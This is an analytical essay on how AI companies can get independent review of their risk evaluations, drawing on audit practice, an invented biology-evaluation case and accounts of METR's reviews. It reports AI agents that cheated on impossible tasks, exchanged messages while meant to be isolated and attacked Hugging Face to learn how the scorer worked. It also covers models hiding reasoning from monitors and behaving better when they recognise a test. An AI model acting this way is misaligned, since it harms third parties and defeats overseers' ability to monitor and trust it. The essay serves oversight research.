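Another measure, NIST's control CA-6(1), requires several officials from the same organisation to authorise a system jointly. NIST considers that this makes the decision more independent. At an AI company, the benefit depends on who the second official is, because two executives who both approved the previous risk report share a reason to find that it was sound.

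An expiry date limits how long the company relies on a review that may have missed a flaw, though it doesn't help find the flaw. Under the current bank guidance, a bank that must use a model before validating it should explain the model's limitations to the people concerned and consider controls such as limits on use or closer monitoring. An AI company could likewise approve a model for only 60 days and for a restricted group of customers. The approval should also lapse if the company substantially changes the model or the evaluation, because A will not have reviewed the new version.

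Later outside review is the only measure here that can supply a disinterested expert, but under the last of the card industry's tests it cannot make up for the lack of independent review earlier. If the outside expert finds after two months that the tasks were too easy, customers have already had two months' access. The company can then withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but not one whose files others have downloaded. Later review is therefore a reasonable part of a package of controls for hosted models, but a poor one for downloadable models.

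### Internal audit as a permanent home for these controls

Somebody has to check that the company actually applies its substitutes, and an internal audit function could do this. In a 2024 paper, Jonas Schuett was among the first to argue that internal audit could provide assurance about risks in AI companies that tests of individual models do not cover. Gomez and colleagues report that he also warned that audits may slow releases, that auditors need rare technical skills, and that real independence is hard to preserve in fast-moving, founder-led companies.

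Gomez and colleagues compare three ways to staff such a function. An in-house team knows the company and can examine secret material without sending it elsewhere, but outsiders may see its work as "marking one's own homework". Auditors hired from the safety teams bring expertise but may end up auditing controls they recently designed, so the researchers call for clear cooling-off periods. Reviewer A would be an attractive recruit for this kind of team but could not audit the biology evaluation until a cooling-off period had passed.

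Under a shared arrangement, an employee heads the function and outside specialists join particular audits. The company can restrict the most sensitive material to its own auditors, or to the head alone, while the specialists work from checked answers and structured questions. METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage risk in roughly this way, relying mainly on answers about detailed assumptions instead of inspecting the sensitive evidence itself. This protects secrets, but an outsider who sees only answers depends on the people who write them. If A supplied the answers about the biology evaluation, her view of the design would still shape the result.

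Contracting out the whole function is quick and brings experience of audit methods. It also gives an outside firm the widest access to sensitive information, and the firm may know little about how the company works. If the firm also sells consultancy to the company, it has its own conflict of interest. The choice need not be permanent. The British bank Monzo began with a contracted function, moved to a shared one and then brought most of the work in-house between 2018 and 2024.

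| Staffing | Obstacles to independence | Obstacles to expertise | Risk to secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Shared | Low | Low | Medium |
| Contracted | Low | Medium | High |

Gomez and colleagues based the ratings in the table on judgement rather than measurement. They prefer an internal head of audit who can bring in outside specialists, but concede that this takes more coordination and a clear division of responsibility.

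Even an audit function without a biologist could do useful work. Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of models, of the technical systems around them, and of governance, which means who decides what and with which information. Model audits need scarce specialists, and their findings go out of date fastest. Governance audits are cheaper and produce longer-lasting findings. An ordinary auditor could therefore check whether the company disclosed A's role, whether a dissent reached the directors in time, and whether anyone kept relying on an approval after it expired. The researchers warn that a company can have good governance on paper and still fail technically. They cite the credit bureau Equifax, which had documented risk procedures in 2017 but failed to fix a known flaw that attackers then exploited.

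Gomez and colleagues describe rapid reviews that give limited assurance within six to eight weeks. The invented company has six weeks before the release, so an auditor who started at once might finish such a review of its procedures in time. Limited assurance means that the auditor has done less work and can support a narrower conclusion, which the company would have to make clear to its board.

### A control package for the biology evaluation

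To test the package fairly, suppose the facts are slightly different. The company engaged an outside biologist in good time, but she has fallen ill, and her replacement needs eight weeks to be cleared. Poor planning did not cause the shortage. Attackers are also exploiting a flaw in the current model that the new one fixes, so waiting now carries a safety risk. The evaluation team has not yet run the new model.

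A director with no part in the release decision agrees to let A review the design. Before A writes the review, the director consults a university scientist, who doesn't need to see the tasks, and fixes the range of 10, 20 and 40 attempts. In the review, A must explain each choice that could change the result.

C becomes the named opponent. She runs the evaluation but wrote neither the tasks nor the scoring rule, so she has less to defend than A or B. Because her manager is waiting for the release, the director appraises her work as opponent instead. D rescores a random sample from the logs. Any employee who disagrees with A may write to the director before the decision.

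The standard's worksheet for compensating controls asks for six entries, and the company could complete it as follows.

| Entry | The company's answer |
|---|---|
| Constraint | The outside reviewer is ill, her replacement needs eight weeks, and attackers are exploiting a flaw in the current model |
| Controls | A's disclosed review, attempts fixed by the director, C as opponent, D's rescoring, early dissent and a restricted release |
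| Objective | A knowledgeable person with no stake and enough standing tests whether the evaluation would detect a dangerous model |
| Added risk | A overlooks flaws in her own choices, and C accepts tasks that she has used for months |
| Validation | An auditor who did not design the package plants a few scoring errors in a copy of the logs to see whether D finds them, and checks that C's objections received answers |
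| Maintenance | Approval ends 60 days after release; the replacement expert has access from day 14 |

The package deals well with the number of attempts, because the director's range takes that choice away from A. It also gives a fair chance of finding widespread scoring errors. But it does not provide a disinterested person who can judge whether the tasks resemble the hard steps in making a weapon. C can challenge the tasks, but she may prefer not to discover that they are poor, because that would mean she has been running a poor evaluation.

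More attempts do not solve this problem, because if the tasks measure the wrong skills, 40 attempts at each will still measure the wrong skills. The 2011 bank guidance similarly warned that an extreme value is not necessarily cautious if the model behind it is wrong.

The package therefore does not meet the requirement for a similar level of defence on the most important point. It can justify a restricted release, with the strictest biological filter and only for customers who need the security fix, but it does not justify telling the board that the programme has had the equivalent of an independent review. The risk report should state that nobody independent has assessed the tasks, and the approving executive should take this into account when deciding.

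### How to stop an exception from becoming permanent

Opponents of this approach expect companies to keep using the exception after the emergency has passed. The first exception takes weeks to negotiate, but after that a company can just copy the old form and change the date. At the industry's usual pace of release, a company could use the package three times in a year. By then A would be the regular reviewer of her own evaluation without anyone having decided that she should be.

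The written rules offer only partial protection. PCI DSS requires an assessor to examine compensating controls every year, but its section on them sets no limit on renewals, so a company can keep a control for as long as the constraint lasts and the control passes. The Chartered IIA advises audit heads to record a permanent departure from the standards in the function's charter, and a temporary one in its strategy with the steps that will end it. A company that follows this advice must at least say which kind of departure it has, and the board can see that "temporary" is wrong if the same exception appears in the strategy for a third year.

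Supporters of the package have a better answer if the approval expires by default and its expiry restricts use of the model. In the invented case, the replacement expert gets access 14 days after the release and has 46 days to finish before the approval lapses. If she has not cleared the evaluation by day 60, the company withdraws the model or keeps only the uses that the director has separately judged safe. The approving executive cannot extend the deadline.

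Withdrawing the model will still be hard once customers rely on it, which is another reason to restrict the first release. The director may also face a new emergency on day 59. A company can prepare for this by allowing at most one extension, requiring a board vote, and barring A from acting as reviewer a second time. It should also pay to have at least two outside experts cleared, because a single substitute can fall ill too.

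These rules discourage a repeat but cannot prevent one, because the board can repeal any limit it adopts. If qualified outsiders remain unavailable for years, the company should record the arrangement as permanent and give it less weight in every release decision. If outsiders are available and the company keeps finding reasons not to use them, the opponents are right and the case for keeping the expert no longer applies.

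## The case for handing the review to outsiders

Fixed bars, case-by-case judgement and compensating controls all leave most of the review with people who work for the company. Reviewer D did not design the biology evaluation, but D has the same employer as Reviewer A, holds the same kind of shares and has been hearing about the same release date for months. Advocates of outside review conclude that recusing A removes her attachment to her own threshold, but the colleague who replaces her still has an interest in a favourable answer.

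A shared interest is particularly damaging because it makes colleagues err at the same time. Suppose each internal reviewer misses 50% of serious flaws when the company is in a hurry and 10% when it is not, and the company is in a hurry half the time. Each reviewer then misses 30% of serious flaws overall. If two reviewers' errors were independent, both would miss the same flaw 9% of the time. Because the same hurry affects both, the figure is 13%. Replacing one of them with an outsider who also misses 30%, but is unaffected by the company's hurry, would bring it back to 9%.

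That advantage disappears if the outsider misses more than about 43% of flaws, which could easily happen if the company gives her too little access. These numbers are invented, but much of the dispute is about whether an outsider's independence makes up for her more limited access.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has invited METR to review its risk assessments several times since 2025. The first one METR reviewed was about sabotage risk, the danger that a model acting on its own, against its developers' intentions, contributes to a later catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged this risk very low but not fully negligible for the models then in use. Anthropic published two reviews alongside the report, one by its employees Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger and one by METR.

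For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), a small team received the draft report on 20 August and published its findings on 28 October. The team read the unredacted text and some internal test data, and asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions in writing. METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to check whether their accounts matched. It completed only one such interview before publication, and noticed no substantial inconsistency.

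The list of assumptions led to a correction. Models of this kind write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors read that text for signs of bad intentions. Penalising a model during training for what it writes there may teach it to hide such reasoning. Anthropic first told METR that there had been negligible pressure of this kind. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. An employee could have asked the same question, but METR had a particular reason to press it because its own published conclusion would depend on the answer.

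METR agreed that the risk was low. An earlier version of its review listed six significant and 17 minor issues. The final version listed three significant and nine minor issues, partly because Anthropic had dealt with many of the earlier ones. The main remaining disagreement was whether the model might pursue bad aims almost by instinct, without writing anything down for a monitor to find.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, took much less time. METR received the draft on 11 February, asked for clarification on more than two dozen points and sent Anthropic its review two weeks later. Its main objection was to the tests for harmful aims, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Its second major objection was to the evidence about what the model could do unaided, which came mainly from a survey of 16 Anthropic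 employees. Anthropic had gone back to those who first answered positively, and METR warned that this might have pressured them to change their answers.

Anthropic revised the report, and METR then withdrew two significant and six minor issues. METR published reviews of both versions and recommended the first to readers. This was sensible, because a review of the corrected text alone would have hidden how much the report had changed in response to the outside reviewers. But METR (2026) acknowledged that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer working before the release would not have had that reassurance.

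In May, METR disagreed more sharply. Anthropic had argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) found that the company's report did not adequately support this conclusion, and that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as negative. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. Finding the miscounted answer took no rare expertise, which suggests that outsiders can be useful even where the company's own staff know the subject better.

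### What the internal stress-testing team adds

In both sabotage reviews, METR also read a draft by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, employees who review the company's case that its models are safe. They resemble the internal opponent in the control package for the biology evaluation, but their role is permanent.

Internal and outside reviewers can help each other. The internal team can examine secret material without negotiating access, and outsiders can learn from its draft where informed employees have doubts. METR, as an outsider, has no Anthropic report of its own to defend. But an outsider who reads the internal critique first may look only where the insiders looked, in which case the second review adds little. A company can easily avoid this by having the outsiders write down their concerns before they read the internal draft.

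### What preparing for outsiders brought to light

Preparing material for outside reviewers can also uncover problems before they read it. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that scan missed a set of transcripts, which staff discovered in August while assembling material for METR. The set contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

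A team has more reason to check that a file is complete when it must hand over the whole file than when an internal reader can always ask for more later. The company may have found the missing transcripts eventually, though, and it reported the omission itself. The episode also counts slightly against outsiders, since one outside partner had built all four evaluations, in which a misconfiguration connected the models to the open internet.

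### Autumn 2026

METR's reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report varied greatly in depth. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. The review of the section on automated research was part of a much larger exercise, in which METR interviewed Anthropic's staff and studied internal data that the company supplied over about 11 weeks (Scripps News, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

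Readers can check little of the reasoning behind that estimate. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its reviewers found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was free to state its broad conclusions about risk, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR.

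His argument is reasonable, but it means that readers who could not inspect Anthropic's evidence now have METR's word as well as the company's. That is an improvement only to the extent that they have reason to trust METR.

Anthropic's governance rules did not require an outside review of the August report either. Zvi (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to request one but had not done so when the report came out, and he recommended that the trustees do so next time.

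### A competitor as reviewer

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tried using a competitor as the outside reviewer. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, and both published their findings in August. OpenAI's staff found that Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy. Anthropic's staff found that two of OpenAI's general-purpose models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, cooperated with simulated misuse more readily than expected.

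A competitor has expertise and equipment that most outsiders lack, and its tests may expose behaviour that a developer's own tests were not designed to detect. It also gains if its rival looks unsafe. When the testing is mutual, each company also has a reason to be lenient, because a harsh report invites one in return. The exercise covered the behaviour of finished models, so it could not show whether either company had made sound decisions about thresholds or releases. In the invented case, a rival's biologists could run their own tasks on the new model, but the company would be very unlikely to let them read A's.

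### The Hugging Face investigation

The most intensive outside work at OpenAI followed the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found.

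OpenAI had been testing whether its agents could break into target software through one specified weakness. Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, and agents that received them began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, seemingly mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. People had previously believed that one or two agents carried out the attack, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

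The investigators' persistence in seeking data mattered at least as much as their analysis. On the first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. Selecting this way can make an incident look narrower than it was, because it leaves out agents that planned or helped without breaking in. After the investigators noted the gap in their draft, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the main message board. The investigators traced a random sample of messages to the agents that wrote them, and estimated that their set of transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

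The outside investigators could not question the model behind most of the attack, and OpenAI said its own researchers had no access to it either. They also had far too much text to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that accounted for about 5% of the agents involved. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. When outsiders use the company's own model to investigate, they reintroduce a form of self-review.

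More importantly, the scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat, according to the report published by Redwood Research. The investigators and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions about which models took part, what instructions they had, and what they did and why. Independence matters most for the excluded topics, because OpenAI's managers have earlier decisions to defend there.

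OpenAI published its own findings on the same day as the outside investigators (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI had drawn partly on the investigators' work, but they had not seen or checked its report, so neither report is a review of the other. METR has since argued that independent researchers should lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and should be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

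### Access and control compared

Auditors commonly classify audits by who carries them out: the organisation itself (first-party), someone with an interest in it, such as a customer (second-party), or an independent body (third-party). METR's work is third-party, but the terms on which it worked varied so much between engagements that readers can learn little from the label about how far to rely on the result.

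| Engagement | What the outsiders used | Company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pilot sabotage report, 2025 | Unredacted report, written answers, calls with staff | Review before publication; no changes made |
| Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, 2026 | Unredacted report, answers to more than two dozen questions | Veto and redaction; METR reworded one minor issue |
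| Misalignment section of Anthropic's August 2026 report | The internal report alone | Veto and redaction; no redactions made |
| Acceleration of research at Anthropic, 2026 | Internal data and staff interviews | Redaction; most of the most informative evidence withheld |
| Hugging Face incident, 2026 | About 1,300 transcripts, the message board, talks with nine researchers | Redaction; at most 30 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning |

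A veto harms a reviewer's independence more than a right to redact does, because a company can use it to suppress an unwelcome conclusion without the public knowing it existed. METR accepted Anthropic's veto while the arrangement was a trial and said it wanted to move to redaction only. By November 2026 it had made that change for the research-acceleration work, and had also gained the right to disclose whether its findings depended on anything redacted. Without that right, an outside reviewer cannot warn readers when a redaction has removed the basis for a conclusion.

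### Pledges and legislation

None of these engagements gave METR a right to come back. In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment.

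The team at Anthropic consists of six METR researchers, according to comments from security firms collected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. McCandlish says that the work behind METR's November findings began well before the pledge and is separate from it, so those findings don't show how well the embedded team performs. At OpenAI, a METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors the company's internal agents and found several new weaknesses, as METR reported in October. That work was valuable, but it did not provide the continuing access that Altman promised.

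Under the pledge, the evaluators' independence rests mainly on their being outside the company. Anthropic has added that they should hold no equity in it. But the company can still end the arrangement, which gives the evaluators a reason to stay on good terms with it.

Governments could give outside reviewers a legal right of access, but the White House has so far preferred voluntary commitments. The accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed with President Trump on 29 September covers an external auditor, internal controls and a board committee. It has no legal force, so a company that appointed an auditor unwilling to challenge it would risk embarrassment but no legal penalty.

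Two California bills introduced in 2025 focused on the auditors. Under SB 813, the state's attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models, taking into account their independence from the industry. Developers of certified models would have gained some protection in lawsuits. That protection would give companies a reason to seek out the most lenient certifier, so the scheme depends on the attorney general's check on independence. Under AB 1405, as introduced, AI auditors would enrol with a state agency, and the public could report misconduct by them. Such a register would help a company's board find an auditor with a clean record, but it would not help the auditor gain access to the company.

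### Whether the outsiders are independent

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and because Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has over it.

METR has a fairly good defence against charges of financial bias. It is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it assesses, and in August 2026 it reported commitments of around $71 million over six months. A field experiment with auditors of industrial pollution suggests that it matters who pays them. Companies do give METR free use of their models, which it needs for research as well as for reviews. During the six days at OpenAI, the investigators used credits worth roughly $400,000. Any single credit is unlikely to sway anybody, but an organisation that studies advanced models could not do its work if developers stopped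 supplying them.

Dependence on access is the greater weakness, and METR's own staff have documented it. Wijk and colleagues wrote that they were aware of the risk of discouraging AI companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their substantive conclusions. Auditors would call this influence a self-interest threat. The investigators' motive was public-spirited, because a company that regrets its openness may keep the next incident to itself. But readers cannot tell which passages would have been more critical without this concern.

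Donations could replace fees, but a donor cannot buy access to a company's files. Only a legal right of access, or a multi-year contract that the company cannot cancel over an unwelcome finding, would remove this pressure. Until then, readers can at least use disclosures like the one Wijk and colleagues made to see where to be careful.

Social ties are harder to deal with. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. He thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself under the rules for accountants, who normally cannot audit people they have lived with or dated. Anthropic's published criteria would exclude an individual reviewer with a partner or housemate at the company, but not one who has a friend there or hopes to work there next year.

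It is unclear from METR's record whether these ties have softened its judgement. It has criticised Anthropic's evidence in public, and in May it said the company's argument was inadequate. But it also agreed in each of these reviews that the overall risk was low. If the risk really was low, a sympathetic reviewer and a strict independent one could both have written these reviews.

The objection is weaker for biology than for sabotage by AI models. The people who study whether a model might hide its reasoning mostly belong to a small circle, but thousands of scientists understand laboratory work and have never met anyone from an AI company. For the biology evaluation, the company could pair one of these scientists with an evaluator who knows how AI tests can mislead, and ask both to disclose their shares, friendships and job applications.

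### Whether outsiders can see enough

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag, objects that six people cannot audit a leading AI company. He points out that employee-level access would give them as many documents as an employee has, and reading them could take up most of the team's time. Large banks, by comparison, have whole teams of resident examiners. Krell works for a security vendor and might benefit from a larger market for audits, but his point about the workload is hard to dispute.

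The shortage also concentrates judgement in one organisation. METR reviews Anthropic's reports, investigated OpenAI's incident, and assessed the danger from internal agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). If METR's researchers share a blind spot, all four companies may have the same undetected problem. A company that wants a second opinion should therefore sometimes choose a less experienced reviewer over the usual one.

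The shortage of qualified outsiders is a better reason to choose their task carefully than to keep the review inside. Six people cannot follow everything Anthropic does, but two could examine the three or four choices on which a biology evaluation depends. Ordinary auditors can check the rest of the procedure.

Even a large outside team may not see enough. In the 2025 pilot, METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power separated its models, information it considered important. Giving outsiders better access also creates a security risk, because each one who holds secret material is another target for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

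Having outsiders work on the company's premises reduces both problems, because they can read the files without taking them away. But an evaluator who works alongside the biology team for two years will come to trust its shortcuts, much as Reviewer B trusts Reviewer A's. Bank supervisors rotate their examiners, and evaluators at AI companies could be rotated too if there were enough of them.

### The invented case under outside review

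In the invented case, the outside expert gains access in week 8, two weeks after the planned release. METR took two weeks to produce a first draft on Claude Opus 4.6 and spent another week on revisions. At that pace, the expert would finish in week 11, five weeks after the planned release. At the pace of the 2025 pilot, which took about ten weeks, she would finish in week 18, twelve weeks after the planned release.

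Major models come out about 110 days apart, so five weeks is roughly a third of the usual interval and twelve weeks is about three-quarters. Advocates of outside review would readily accept five weeks. Twelve weeks would cause a serious commercial loss and would tempt a company to drop the review altogether. The expert can shorten the work by reviewing only the design of the evaluation, which no unconflicted employee can judge, and leaving the scores and the computer security to D.

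A limited release in week six is the next best choice, provided that its safety does not depend on the evaluation that nobody independent has checked. Giving the model to fewer customers because it scored below A's threshold would not meet this condition. The company would have to assume that the model is dangerous and admit only vetted customers whose work is unrelated to biology. It would delay wider release until the expert's review.

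Releasing the model first and reviewing it afterwards is the most convenient option and gives the least protection. When METR assessed whether Claude Opus 4.6 was prone to sabotage, it could take some reassurance from weeks of public use, since many users would have had a chance to notice odd behaviour. But someone building a biological weapon would hide the work and might need months to finish it, so the expert could learn almost nothing about whether A's tasks were too easy from five weeks without a reported incident after the release.

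Whichever date the company chooses, it should settle the terms before the expert starts. She should select her own sample of transcripts, because OpenAI's first selection was too narrow. Her review should cover the choice of threshold and the executive's earlier release decisions, which a company could most easily declare out of scope. The company may remove details that would help a weapon-maker, but it should have no veto, and she should be free to say if a deletion affected her conclusion. A director who had no part in setting the release date should decide disputes over redactions, since the approving executive would otherwise be editing a review of his own work.

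## Whether people judge their own earlier decisions too favourably

Waiting at least five weeks for the outside expert makes sense only if Reviewer A is a worse judge of the biology evaluation because she designed it. Supporters of fixed bars believe that she is a worse judge and cannot tell. If the bias is small, or if she can notice it and correct for it, the company can keep her away from the few points that matter and use her knowledge for the rest. A large bias that she cannot see would be a reason to use a fixed bar or an outside reviewer.

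Psychologists and accounting researchers have studied how strongly people favour their own earlier decisions and how aware they are of doing so. Their subjects were auditors, bank lenders and paid volunteers, so applying the results to an AI company takes some guesswork.

### Internal auditors who helped with the work under review

Internal auditors are the closest comparison, because they review their own employer and have sometimes helped build what they review. Plumlee (1985), in *The Standard of Objectivity for Internal Auditors*, examined how memory and bias influence their objectivity.

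Church and Schneider's *Internal Auditor Involvement In Internal Control System Design?* (1992) reports the most favourable result for A. They expected that auditors who had helped design a control system might be reluctant to find fault with it, but found that these auditors stayed objective. The auditors' situation is very close to A's, so supporters of case-by-case judgement can fairly cite the result.

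However, a study that finds no bias is convincing only if it was large enough to detect it. Suppose designing a system makes auditors more lenient by 0.4 of a standard deviation. With 30 auditors in each group, researchers would get a statistically significant result only about a third of the time. They would need about 100 in each group to get one 80% of the time.

A later experiment did find some leniency. In *Do Consulting Services Performed by Internal Auditors Influence Their Subsequent Assessments*, Gramling, Schneider and Bhaskar (2018) asked internal auditors whether a fault in a company's financial controls was a "material weakness", the most serious grade. Auditors who had previously advised the company were less likely than others to say so, but only if the fault was directly related to their advice. The researchers call this "some evidence" because their samples were small and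 a fairly high share of participants failed questions testing whether they had taken in the key facts.

If the finding is right, A would probably be too lenient about her choice of ten attempts per task but could still judge the filter fairly. This supports dividing a risk report by chapter, as the director did in the invented case, more than it supports excluding A from the whole report. These auditors had only given advice, so the finding also suggests that people can become lenient about work they were never formally responsible for.

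De Zwaan, Stewart and Subramaniam (2011), in *Internal Audit Involvement in Enterprise Risk Management*, looked at whether auditors would report a failure they already knew about. They sent a questionnaire to 300 certified internal auditors in Australia, and the 117 who replied had an average of more than 12 years' experience. They read about a fictional construction company whose audit staff had discovered a serious breakdown in its procedures for managing risk. In one version, the chief internal auditor had only done work that the Institute of Internal Auditors considers appropriate for auditors. In the other, the chief had also decided how the company should respond to risks and imposed some of its procedures.

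Participants thought the heavily involved chief would be less willing to report the breakdown to the audit committee, the part of the board that oversees auditors. In the scenario, the chief had an opportunity to keep quiet, since the company's external auditors were unlikely to find the problem, and a motive, since the breakdown could affect the performance ratings of those involved. A strong relationship with the committee made no apparent difference.

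These auditors predicted what a fictional colleague would do, and they may suspect a colleague more readily than themselves. The chief also knew about the breakdown from the start, so the experiment is about candour, whereas the other two studies are about judgement. A might never see that ten attempts are too few, or she might see it and say nothing. A second reader could help in the first case, while in the second the company mainly needs to reduce what she stands to lose by speaking up.

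### Partisan roles and private judgement

The best evidence on awareness comes from three experiments in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010). The first involved 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms, though nine of the auditors later asked the researchers to leave out their answers. Each auditor read five cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer, on subjects such as when to record revenue and how to treat research costs. Half read that the company in question had hired them as its external auditor, and half that they were working for an outside investor.

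Auditors working for the company approved its accounting in 29% of cases on average, compared with 21% for those working for the investor, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. Neither age nor experience affected the results, so there is little reason to expect a senior reviewer to be unaffected.

The difference of eight percentage points is modest, but it appeared even though the auditors had no real client, no fee at stake and no need to justify their answers to anyone. They also had reason to be careful, because the consent form had "Auditor independence and bias" in its title and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, a firm that closed after its conviction for obstructing justice. However, the cases had no agreed solution, so the experiment shows that the auditors' role influenced them but not which group was closer to the truth. When the auditors had to give their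 own valuations, the difference was in the same direction but not statistically significant.

The other two experiments come closer to A's position, because the participants first took a side and then judged the same matter impartially. Each involved 112 paid volunteers in groups of four. Two played the buyer and seller of a company, and two played their agents. The agents advised their clients on a price in a report that both sides could see. They then gave the experimenters a private valuation, meant to be as impartial as possible, and earned an extra $3 if it was within $3 million of a panel of professors' valuation of $14 million.

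The payment for accuracy did not remove the influence of the role. In both experiments, sellers' agents privately valued the company slightly more than one standard deviation higher than buyers' agents did. The researchers also asked the agents how far their role had shifted their valuation. The last row of the table shows the sum of the average shifts that the two sides reported.

| | Experiment on pay | Experiment on relationships |
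|---|---|---|
| Sellers' agents, average private valuation | $17.6 million | $16.5 million |
| Buyers' agents, average private valuation | $9.8 million | $11.3 million |
| Actual gap | $7.8 million | $5.2 million |
| Gap according to the agents' own estimates of their bias | $1.0 million | $1.8 million |

The agents knew they were biased. In the experiment on pay, they rated the influence of their role at an average of 4.6 on a scale from 0 to 10. But their estimates accounted for only about an eighth of the gap in that experiment and a third in the other. They were also poor judges of their own accuracy. In the experiment on relationships, 57% of the agents bet that their valuation was within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25% of all the agents' valuations were that close.

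This somewhat changes the argument for fixed bars, whose supporters expect a biased reviewer to say sincerely that she is objective. Moore's volunteers were more self-aware, and A might well admit that her past role affects her. The danger is that she would then correct for it only slightly and consider the problem solved.

Money does not seem to have caused the bias. Some agents received a fixed $9 and gained nothing from a good deal for their client, yet their private valuations also favoured the client. Moore and colleagues found no significant difference between the methods of payment. But the test had only about nine agents for each combination of role and payment, and the sums were tiny compared with the shares an AI researcher may own, so it does not show that shares are harmless. Still, a company that removes every financial interest from a review should not assume that it has removed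 the bias.

The closeness of the relationship made no significant difference either. Some agents never met their clients, and others chatted with them for a few minutes about their home towns and hobbies. We can infer little from this about A and B, because building an evaluation together is a much closer relationship than a few minutes of conversation.

The volunteers were serving a client as well as standing by their earlier advice, and the experiments cannot fully separate the two influences. A no longer reports to anyone on the evaluation team, so loyalty to a client may not influence her. But her earlier position is much more her own than theirs was, because she chose it herself and has had longer to become attached to it.

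### Loyalty to the employer

Part of what looks like attachment to one's own work may be loyalty to the company, which would remain if A stepped aside for a colleague. Brody, Haynes and White (2014), in *The impact of audit reforms on objectivity*, asked auditors how likely a company's inventory was to have become obsolete. The company was about to take part in a takeover, as buyer or seller. A buyer would like the inventory to be worth less, because that lowers the price. Internal auditors thought obsolescence more likely when advising the buyer than when advising the seller, but external auditors' judgements did not differ in this way.

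This result gives some support to outside review, but it does not fit easily with the experiment by Moore and colleagues, in which auditors from an outside firm leaned towards the company that had hired them. Brody and colleagues were testing whether recent reforms had made auditors more objective, and the reforms may have done so. The tasks also differed, and estimating whether goods will sell may leave less room for interpretation than choosing between accounting treatments. Working for an outside firm apparently gives auditors some protection against bias, but the protection is not reliable.

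Career prospects can also influence a reviewer's judgement. Hoos, Messier and colleagues (2018), in *An Experimental Investigation of the Interaction Effect of Management Training Ground*, found that internal auditors gave investment recommendations closer to what management wanted when the company used internal audit as a training ground for future managers. The researchers also found, unexpectedly, that auditors gave more favourable recommendations to the audit committee than to management. An AI company therefore cannot assume that its reviewers will be more critical if they report to a director.

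Gramling and Schneider (2018), in *Effects of reporting relationship and type of internal control deficiency*, found that internal auditors rated some faults in procedures as less serious when management had the main influence over the audit function. They warned that auditors overseen by the audit committee may likewise understate the committee's failings.

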